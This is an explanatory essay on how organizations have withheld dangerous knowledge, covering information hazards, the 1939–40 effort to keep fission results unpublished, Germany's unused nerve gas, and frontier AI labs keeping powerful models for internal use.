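# How organizations have held dangerous knowledge without using it

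## What does it mean to hold dangerous knowledge without using it?

An organization is "holding back" when it has a dangerous capability, or the knowledge to build one, and does not publish, build, use or release it. In 1940, a group of physicists kept uranium research out of the journals. Germany manufactured nerve gas during the Second World War and never used it in battle. Today some companies train AI models that they run themselves and decline to sell. The subject used to interest mainly historians of weapons and science, but it is now a practical concern for the companies that build the most capable AI.

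### Four ways of holding back

An organization can refrain from publishing a finding, from building the device it makes possible, from using the device, or from letting anybody else have it. Organizations do some of these without the others more often than one might expect. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who campaigned for silence about nuclear fission, also drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that the letter warned of German nuclear weapons research and urged an American counter-effort. Szilard wanted to keep the results from Germany but did not want them to go unused.

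Other cases split along different lines:

| Case | What people did | What they held back from |
|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–40 | Ran the experiments and pressed for a government effort | Publishing the results |
| German nerve gas | Manufactured it | Using it in battle |
| Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Built and deployed them | Exploding them in war |
| American germ weapons | Built them, then closed the programme | Using them, and later keeping them |
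| Soviet germ weapons | Enlarged the programme | Telling the outside world |
| Cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Discovered new methods | Publishing them |
| Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Altered the virus | Publishing the details, for a time |
| AI models in 2026 | Trained them and put them to work in-house | Releasing them |

It matters which of the four an organization has chosen, because some are much easier to reverse than others. A government that leaves a weapon in its bunker today can use it tomorrow. But no organization can take back a method once it is in print, and every reader with the means can then decide whether to build and use what it describes.

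A country can know a great deal about nuclear weapons and still be years away from having one, because building one also takes considerable resources. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a list, which he calls incomplete, of what a state needs besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test.

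### Information hazards

The case for not publishing rests on the uncomfortable idea that true information can hurt people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sets false information aside because people already accept that it can do harm.

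Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea that fission could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works is even more useful. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because most of the countless ways to do harm are ineffective, and pointing out the potent ones saves an adversary a long search.

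Leaving out the details deals with the data hazard but may do nothing about the other two. Bostrom argues that clumsy suppression can make things worse, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. By the same reasoning, a company that announces that its new model is too dangerous to release has told its competitors that such a model is possible.

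Researchers now use these terms to explain their publishing decisions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited bioscience training perform at or above expert level on dual-use tasks, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The researchers classed the paper as a potential attention hazard. They still published it, with aggregated results and no operational detail, because they argued that withholding it would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

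This kind of caution can make a danger harder to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scientists who study how much AI helps with weapons development risk breaching national security laws or weapons treaties, either by running the study or by publishing the results. Many therefore test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and the size of the real danger remains very uncertain.

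Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often no response, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are frequently larger. A society can also invest less in discovering certain things. That option comes before any of the four kinds of holding back, since an organization that never looked has nothing to withhold. Bostrom gives the example of a country that already leads in weapons research. If it can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level, inventing faster might not widen its lead at all, and would hurry both sides toward more destructive arms.

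### Why a finding outlasts a stockpile

Inspectors can count a stockpile, and a crew can burn it or take it apart, but nobody can count or destroy a finding in the same way. After an agency shreds every copy of a report, the people who read it can still pass on what they learned. Even if they all keep quiet, someone else can find the same thing without access to the secret, which is called independent rediscovery. Former scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, held that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* relates. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies the concern to AI systems that do research, warning that if they generate new knowledge quickly, the spread of dangerous information may be impossible to undo.

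The Manhattan Project veterans were right about the physics, but building a weapon takes more than physics. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, then store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what they have not written down and perhaps cannot, such as the skills workers learn on the job. It fades when people retire and nobody replaces them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts that loss as part of "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex. So when a government closes a programme, it gives up the hardware and gradually loses the tacit knowledge too.

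### Secrecy and restraint

Restraint means that people who know how to do something choose not to do it, although they could and would gain something by it. It differs from secrecy, which concerns who knows, and either can exist without the other. For example, nuclear powers mostly publicize their arsenals, because a weapon has to be known about to deter anyone, but they have not detonated one in war since 1945.

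An organization that has decided not to use a dangerous method may keep it secret from people who would. It may equally use secrecy to hide preparations. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) observes that governments and companies break even strong social norms when they expect to escape the consequences, and that secrecy is one way to escape them. Korzekwa's best example is Soviet research on biological weapons. Organizations also often keep secrets simply to stay ahead of competitors.

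From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether someone is keeping knowledge secret to prevent harm or for personal gain. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in the 1930s Szilard feared what a nuclear chain reaction might do, so he patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money. They were used to researchers withholding a result until it was ready to publish, so that rivals couldn't use a hint to get ahead, but they were unfamiliar with secrecy meant to prevent a disaster.

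Insiders may not judge their own motives well either. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many people who have it. On this view, it is unsurprising that they think publication endangers the country. Some of them will be right, but they would say this whether or not it was true.

One proposed remedy is to keep the content secret but make the decision to restrict it public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity" and proposes a procedure to prevent this. A committee would rule on each restriction, and its members would sign an entry in a public log. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and at least one outside expert. The log would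 show that someone without a stake had reviewed the reasons for secrecy, but not whether the organization was using the knowledge it withheld.

### Five questions for every case

Because silence proves so little, a claim of restraint needs separate evidence on several points:

1. Did the organization have the capability?
2. Could it have gained from use?
3. Who decided against use?
4. What enforced the decision?
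5. How did it end?

An organization must have a capability before it can refrain from using it. The hardest thing to establish is whether the organization stood to gain from using it. The research group AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as situations where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. Korzekwa, reviewing the group's first studies, thinks the biggest reason to doubt them is that nobody can say who was tempted. For example, faster vaccine trials, with volunteers deliberately infected, might have saved many thousands of lives during the covid pandemic and been worth billions or trillions of dollars, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured that value.

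People also err in the other direction. *Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022, Verfassungsblog) argues that they undercount restraint because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built. When a state drops a promising technology over its risks, later observers also tend to say that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas's argument is compatible with Korzekwa's doubt, and together they mean that the records of each case have to show whether there was anything to gain.

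The AI Impacts definition is narrower than the definition of restraint above. An army that leaves its gas in storage for fear of being gassed in return is protecting itself, so it has not resisted a temptation in AI Impacts' sense. It has still shown restraint, provided that using the gas offered some advantage, even one outweighed by the likely retaliation. Such cases are worth keeping, with the motive recorded, because the motive matters a great deal for whether anyone could copy the result.

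Some forms of enforcement govern knowledge. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* takes the term "knowledge-control regime" from Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project. It means an arrangement that allocates rights, duties and restrictions over knowledge. Military classification and patent protection are examples. So are pre-publication review, in which researchers submit work to someone who can ask them to withhold it, and compartmentation, which gives each person only the part of a secret that their work requires. Other forms of enforcement govern objects. Custody is physical control of a weapon or system, and a government can give custody to one body and the authority to order use to another. Verification is an outside check that the organization is keeping to its promised limit.

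A decision to hold dangerous knowledge without using it may end because the secret leaks, a rival rediscovers it, or a new leader reverses the decision. Some of these decisions still hold, but they may not be permanent.

### Why the question now reaches AI companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Each trained model is physically a very large set of numbers called weights, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes as the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

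Model weights are hard to classify as either findings or stockpiles. They can be copied as easily as a document, but they run like a machine, and a thief with enough computers can use them with little of the skill it took to make them. Shevlane points out that AI researchers long shared trained models as a routine part of publishing, so potentially hazardous machines spread around the world with the "diplomatic immunity" of scientific results. Weights are easier to control than a discovery in physics in one respect, because a lab that holds the only copies can delete them, although its staff would still know how to train the model again.

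Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that models in such use often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get, and more powers, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. The practice is ordinary. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and the company put the average gain in staff productivity from a preview version at fourfold, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

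A lab that withholds a model from others usually still uses it and benefits from it. The risks also continue, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues.

Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a dispute over these choices. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some people in the debate want to reserve future models for internal deployment, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Others want the companies to stop training new models, the equivalent of not building the device. The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, goes further and wants the United States and China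 to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, Semafor reported.

For now, the public must largely trust a lab's own account of what it is holding back. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it for independent verification. Labs sometimes invite outsiders to test their systems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

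## Did physicists keep nuclear fission secret in 1939 and 1940?

Physicists tried twice to withhold fission research from publication. The first attempt, in the spring of 1939, failed within a month because a group in Paris would not join. The second, in 1940, stopped almost all American publication on fission, although nobody had the legal power to compel it. Many of the same people took part in both, so comparing them gives a fairly good idea of what voluntary secrecy requires.

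### Szilard's scheme

The patent that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep secret described a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) strikes a nucleus and makes it release more neutrons, which strike other nuclei in turn. Szilard did not know which element would react this way, but in 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart quotes Szilard's prediction that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action."

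For three years there was little to act on, and in December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Then he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany had split the uranium nucleus, and in late January 1939 he cabled to reinstate the patent.

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons, if any, a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted the answer kept from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell this to Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and Columbia's leading nuclear physicist. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility and put the chance at ten per cent. Rabi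 answered that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. In the letter, which survives, he warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments." But he asked for nothing definite. He told Joliot that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publication and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published.

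By then, physicists at Columbia had the same result. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would follow the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay publication.

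Almost immediately, Fermi and Szilard heard that Joliot's group in France had published a paper reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, which was how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his work without him seeing theirs. They asked George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, to decide whether to publish, and he did not decide right away.

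Szilard's friends acted without waiting for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a detailed plan to his friend Hans Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had found what first. The journals would delay printing the papers until it was certain that doing so would cause no harm. Meanwhile the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

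This plan answered two common objections to secrecy by letting authors keep their claim to a discovery and letting physicists in the trusted laboratories continue to read and criticize each other's work. But every laboratory capable of the experiments had to join, since a single publication would release the result and put everyone who had waited at a disadvantage. When Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, asked the British physicist Paul Dirac for support, he said that American scientists might lose out if they held back and others did not.

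Recruitment went well. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, and the group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined and could put any new author in touch with the group. A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results.

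### Why Joliot refused

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late." They had learned that on 24 February an American news service had reported the Carnegie team's detection of neutrons. Those neutrons were of a different kind, which emerges seconds after fission and is too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back to explain this and say that the Carnegie team had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied, "my opinion is to publish now."

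In his letter of 19 April, Joliot explained the refusal by saying that other people were working on the question and that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already clearly set out what fission meant for energy. He said these were his only reasons. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

Joliot's collaborators later recalled further reasons for not joining the pact, Weart reports. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one whose only sponsors, as far as they knew, were two Central European refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. They worried that if rivals published first, the French might struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power. They also expected that papers circulating privately in four countries would reach Germany and the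 Soviet Union anyway. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.

Most of these doubts were reasonable. The doubt about the sponsors would have been the easiest to remove, and Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The French also believed that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, though they had given it some thought. In May 1939 they filed a patent on explosive charges. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) judge some of the patent's ideas about a nuclear weapon entirely valid.

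Pegram now decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, the decision rested partly on a mistake. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard had told Goldhaber himself and had his promise of secrecy. The plan relied on this kind of private sharing.

### What the French results set off

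On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction look possible. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces what followed. Within days Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the German education ministry, and a conference on 29 April resolved to obtain all the uranium in Germany. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about an explosive. In Britain, the paper alarmed George Thomson of Imperial College, and by 26 April a minister was asking for all the Belgian uranium the government could get. Soviet physicists also reacted.

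Weart's judgment that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" seems generous. Silence would probably have caused some delay, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this difficult experiment. But fission was a German discovery, already in print, and whether it released neutrons was an obvious next question. Nobody had proposed including German laboratories in the pact, so nothing would have stopped them from finding out. The novelist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, argued on the eve of the war that there was no secret, because every large laboratory would get the same results.

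### Why it worked in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept printing papers on it. Szilard had told Joliot in July that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that it might later be possible to set up "a sort of second line of defense." In April 1940, Szilard drafted further letters asking whether Joliot had changed his policy now that Germany was reportedly suppressing uranium papers.

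In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to pressure the government. By his own account, he proposed to publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Albert Einstein passed the message on in a letter that reached the White House, and President Roosevelt recommended another meeting of the government's Uranium Committee. The meeting's only result on secrecy was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

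Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, proposed that its research council review papers before publication. (Accounts differ on whether this was in April or around the start of June.) Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, describes the procedure. A journal editor who doubted whether a fission paper should appear sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a small subcommittee that included Pegram and Wigner, then told the editor its decision. The committee let harmless papers through and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

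This pre-publication review was voluntary and closely resembled the plan of 1939. The war explains much of why it worked when the earlier plan had failed. As Breit was writing to editors, the German army was pursuing what remained of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The war had also removed much of the competition that worried the French in 1939, since an American who held back a paper was less likely to see the same result published from Paris or Cambridge.

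Breit also had better standing, since he wrote as the chairman of an Academy subcommittee, while Weisskopf had cabled as a personal friend of one of Joliot's colleagues. Breit needed to persuade only a handful of editors, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. The editors didn't have to judge the danger themselves, and authors had few other ways to reach a large audience.

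Szilard thought Breit's promise of later credit did not fully compensate young physicists without a reputation, who gave up more by not publishing than established ones did. He had suggested to the Uranium Committee that the younger physicists receive extra pay.

### What the journals withheld and what they printed

Shortly before the committee began its work, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on the common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Turner argued that inside a reactor this uranium would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Weart calls the paper a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner hadn't realized this. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not yet exist. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

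On 15 June, the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had observed the first and most essential step of Turner's process but had not connected it with fission weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the outcry helped settle the argument in favour of censorship.

By then the information was no longer secret. Popp and colleagues report that German scientists learned of the letter that month. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of the German project's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, learned from it that he had been considering the wrong element as bomb material. Germany now had an important part of what Turner was withholding, but it did not start a plutonium programme. It lacked a working cyclotron, the machine physicists then needed to make even tiny samples of plutonium.

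After June, physicists continued to withhold their results. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley produced plutonium, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details were not published until after the war. In 1940, Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals and inferred from this that the United States had a programme.

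### Did silence about graphite mislead Germany?

The most famous claim made for the 1940 silence concerns a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, a rare form of water available in quantity only from Norway, and graphite, a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but he complied when Pegram later made the same request.

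In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher value for neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. The Germans gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water for a working reactor. Weart argued in 1976 that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) still attributed the German choice to Bothe's error.

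*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reexamines the German reports and recalculates their results. The figures below are in millibarns, which measure how large a target each nucleus is for a neutron.

| Estimate of carbon's neutron absorption | Millibarns |
|---|---|
| Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | 3.0 |
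| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat of the measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Heisenberg had already predicted the number that Fermi withheld. Park and colleagues think Fermi came so close to the modern value largely by luck, because errors in the experiment made the absorption look smaller than it was. Bothe's figure was too high mainly because of boron impurities, which absorb neutrons strongly. Bothe burned some of the graphite and measured the ash to correct for impurities, but much of the boron had escaped during the burning. Fermi had encountered the same puzzle with burned graphite two weeks earlier.

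The Germans found the problem without help, though the American value might have alerted them to it if it had been published. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months, and a German army review in February 1942 acknowledged it. The review still rejected graphite, on the grounds that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

Park and colleagues conclude that this was right for Germany at the time. Germany's best graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's group considered. Imports of American petroleum coke, the cleanest raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry was very short of coke of any kind. The Americans solved the problem when they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who worked on the British bomb project, also judged Bothe's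 measurements correct and the graphite impure, in a passage quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). Reed has since changed position and, in the 2026 article with Popp and de Klerk, calls the choice of heavy water correct.

So withholding one number probably did not send Germany down the wrong path. Still, a paper by Fermi in mid-1940 would have suggested that a leading physicist took graphite seriously, and it might have led the German army to look for purer material while it still had time. Popp and colleagues argue that the German project had a more basic problem, which was that nobody in it worked out how a bomb would function. Peierls and Otto Frisch did this in Britain in March 1940, in a memorandum that they did not publish. If any single secret mattered, it was more likely that memorandum, although Popp and colleagues think the Germans were capable of the same reasoning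 and were never asked for it.

The silence may also have misled scientists on the Allied side. French scientists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and Weart writes that the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

### From voluntary silence to the Manhattan Project

Once the government took secrecy seriously, it nearly shut out the scientists who had asked for it. In the spring of 1940 Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, did not want Szilard and Fermi at a meeting because the subject was secret. In June Briggs told a committee of scientific advisers at its first meeting that it would dissolve when the meeting ended. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Briggs feared a congressional investigation if the government spent money without result on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens.

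That month Roosevelt placed uranium research under the new National Defense Research Committee. Spending was small at first. Smyth gives a total of about $300,000 for the projects approved by November 1941. The Manhattan Project formally began the following summer. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy quoted in Science for the People, writes that self-censorship turned "surprisingly quickly" into government control of scientific publication.

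Under Szilard's plan, every cooperating laboratory would have seen every paper. The Manhattan Project instead used strict compartmentation, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today. Popp and colleagues cite Wellerstein's estimate that the project had employed about 485,000 people by August 1945. Press censorship remained voluntary. The Office of Censorship screened periodicals for atomic subjects from 1943, but it had no legal power to enforce its requests, according to Physics Today.

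The physicists had wanted to keep a weapon from Germany, and Germany never got one, though mostly for reasons other than their silence. They had not agreed to refrain from building one themselves, and reviewing papers gave them no say over what the government did with the results. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The plutonium was made by the process described in Turner's unpublished paper.

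## Why did Germany never use its nerve gas?

Germany never managed to build the atomic bomb that the physicists feared and guarded against, but it did secretly have nerve gas, a poison that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles and can kill within minutes. The Allies discovered this weapon only as the war in Europe was ending. Historians still disagree about why the German armed forces never used it in battle.

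### From pesticide to stockpile

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was trying to develop pesticides. A spilled drop of a new compound, later known as tabun, gave him a headache, narrowed his pupils and made it hard to breathe. According to the review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 ordinance required the company to report the discovery to the German War Office. In 1938 Schrader's team made sarin, which is more toxic.

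Germany produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun during the war but only 60 tons of sarin, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*, so tabun was its main nerve agent. A factory at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, made it from 1942. The company running it used concentration camp prisoners to produce the gas and fill shells with it. The prisoners had too little protection and suffered severe injuries, as Schmaltz (2017) recounts in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* estimates the filled shells and bombs at 7,000 tons, while the Otago Daily Times' *Deadly War Gas* (September 1945) put them at 10,000.

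Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor who wrote a book on the subject, told HistoryNet that the Allies "had no knowledge whatsoever" of tabun. British forces found stocks of nerve gas in Germany in April 1945, and within two weeks scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare establishment, began testing it on people. The journalist Rob Evans reports that they did not yet know what the compound was or how it harmed the body.

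According to an American army textbook quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), German nerve gas attacks "would have been devastating and might have altered the outcome of that conflict." The usual example is Normandy in 1944, where half a million Allied troops crowded onto a narrow beachhead. Germany conquered Poland and France before it had a working tabun factory, so its failure to use nerve gas then needs no special explanation. The puzzle is why Germany didn't use it from about 1943 onward, when it had the gas and was losing the war.

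### What Ambros told Hitler

Most of the documents that might settle the question are missing. Schmaltz reports that German military agencies and companies began systematically destroying their chemical weapons records in the autumn of 1944, and gave orders only by word of mouth. Much of the evidence about the decision therefore comes from two men the Allies put on trial after the war. Both had good reason to claim they had helped prevent gas warfare.

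One was Otto Ambros, a chemist on I.G. Farben's board who headed an official committee on chemical weapons. His testimony, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, describes a conference with Hitler on 15 May 1943. Ambros presented a table of what the General Staff wanted, what the factories produced and what was in stock. Production of most gases was less than half of what the General Staff wanted. Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more of that gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun.

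Ambros then said he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad. He claimed that information about it had been public since 1902 and that sarin appeared in patents. In the transcript on the history website PHDN, Ambros recalls adding that if Germany used these gases, other countries could soon copy them and make much larger quantities.

Ambros was wrong about what the Allies knew, and Dinan thinks he lied. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. The German patent was secret, and Ambros, as a board member, must have known this. Dinan suspects that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, brought Ambros to the meeting to help him talk Hitler out of using gas.

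This is possible, but Ambros's own testimony counts against it. If he had deceived Hitler to prevent a gas war, saying so would have been an excellent defence. Instead he told the court he had given objective technical advice.

The meeting may also have mattered less than the story suggests. Ambros testified that Hitler himself did not want to use gas, although people around him did. The participants discussed an army proposal to expand tabun production, which the authorities approved and then withdrew a few months later. The advocates of gas tried again in August 1944. The judges wrote cautiously in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* that Ambros "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler."

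Hitler had reason to fear a gas war whether or not he believed the false claim. The Allies had mustard gas and phosgene, an older gas that attacks the lungs, and could have used them immediately. Ambros's warning that other countries could copy tabun was also reasonable, although it would probably have taken them longer than "soon" suggests, since Germany had taken about six years to get from Schrader's accident to mass production.

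### Fear of retaliation

The other witness was Speer, whose testimony in Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* gives the clearest evidence that Germany feared retaliation. He told the Nuremberg court that no one in military circles favoured gas warfare. Sensible army officers thought it "utterly insane", he said, because Allied aircraft would soon have brought catastrophe on unprotected German cities. Its supporters were politicians, mostly Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister; Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary; and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organization.

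The Allies encouraged this fear. According to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, Winston Churchill threatened in 1943 to retaliate if Germany used gas. The Allies could have done so on a large scale. The major powers stored more than 400,000 tons of chemical agents in all, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*. Tabun was far more lethal than most of these agents, but 12,000 tons of it could not have stopped the Allies from retaliating.

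Germany was also poorly prepared to fight a gas war it had started. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said at Nuremberg that the problem was horses. The army relied on them to move supplies, and no gas mask would fit them, according to the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict*. Legro (2000) adds in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of the newest agents could not yet be delivered as weapons when the war began. Early victories with conventional weapons and shortages of raw materials led Germany to make gas a lower priority. These reasons best explain Germany's restraint in the first half of the war. By 1944 Germany had thousands of tons of filled munitions, and the army's horses were a problem mainly because the Allies might gas them.

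There is little solid evidence for the popular explanation that Hitler held back because he had been gassed himself. A British gas attack near Ypres on 14 October 1918 temporarily blinded him, and he spent weeks in hospital. But during the Second World War he insisted on keeping the gas factories running. In October 1944 Speer asked him to let them stop, on the pretext that other industries needed the chemicals, and Hitler refused. Speer testified that he then cut off the ingredients anyway, and that production came to a standstill that winter.

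Fear of retaliation is a less convincing explanation for the last months of the war. Allied bombers had already wrecked many German cities, and Speer agreed in court that Hitler no longer cared whether Germany survived him, which would have made him hard to deter. But he needed subordinates to carry out an attack, and they still had something to lose. Speer said that by then his own main concern was to avoid crimes that the victors could hold against the German people. He had an obvious motive for saying this at his trial, but if he really did stop production, part of Germany's restraint came from officials obstructing their leader. Even so, the existing stockpile remained, and Speer's account does not explain why nobody used it.

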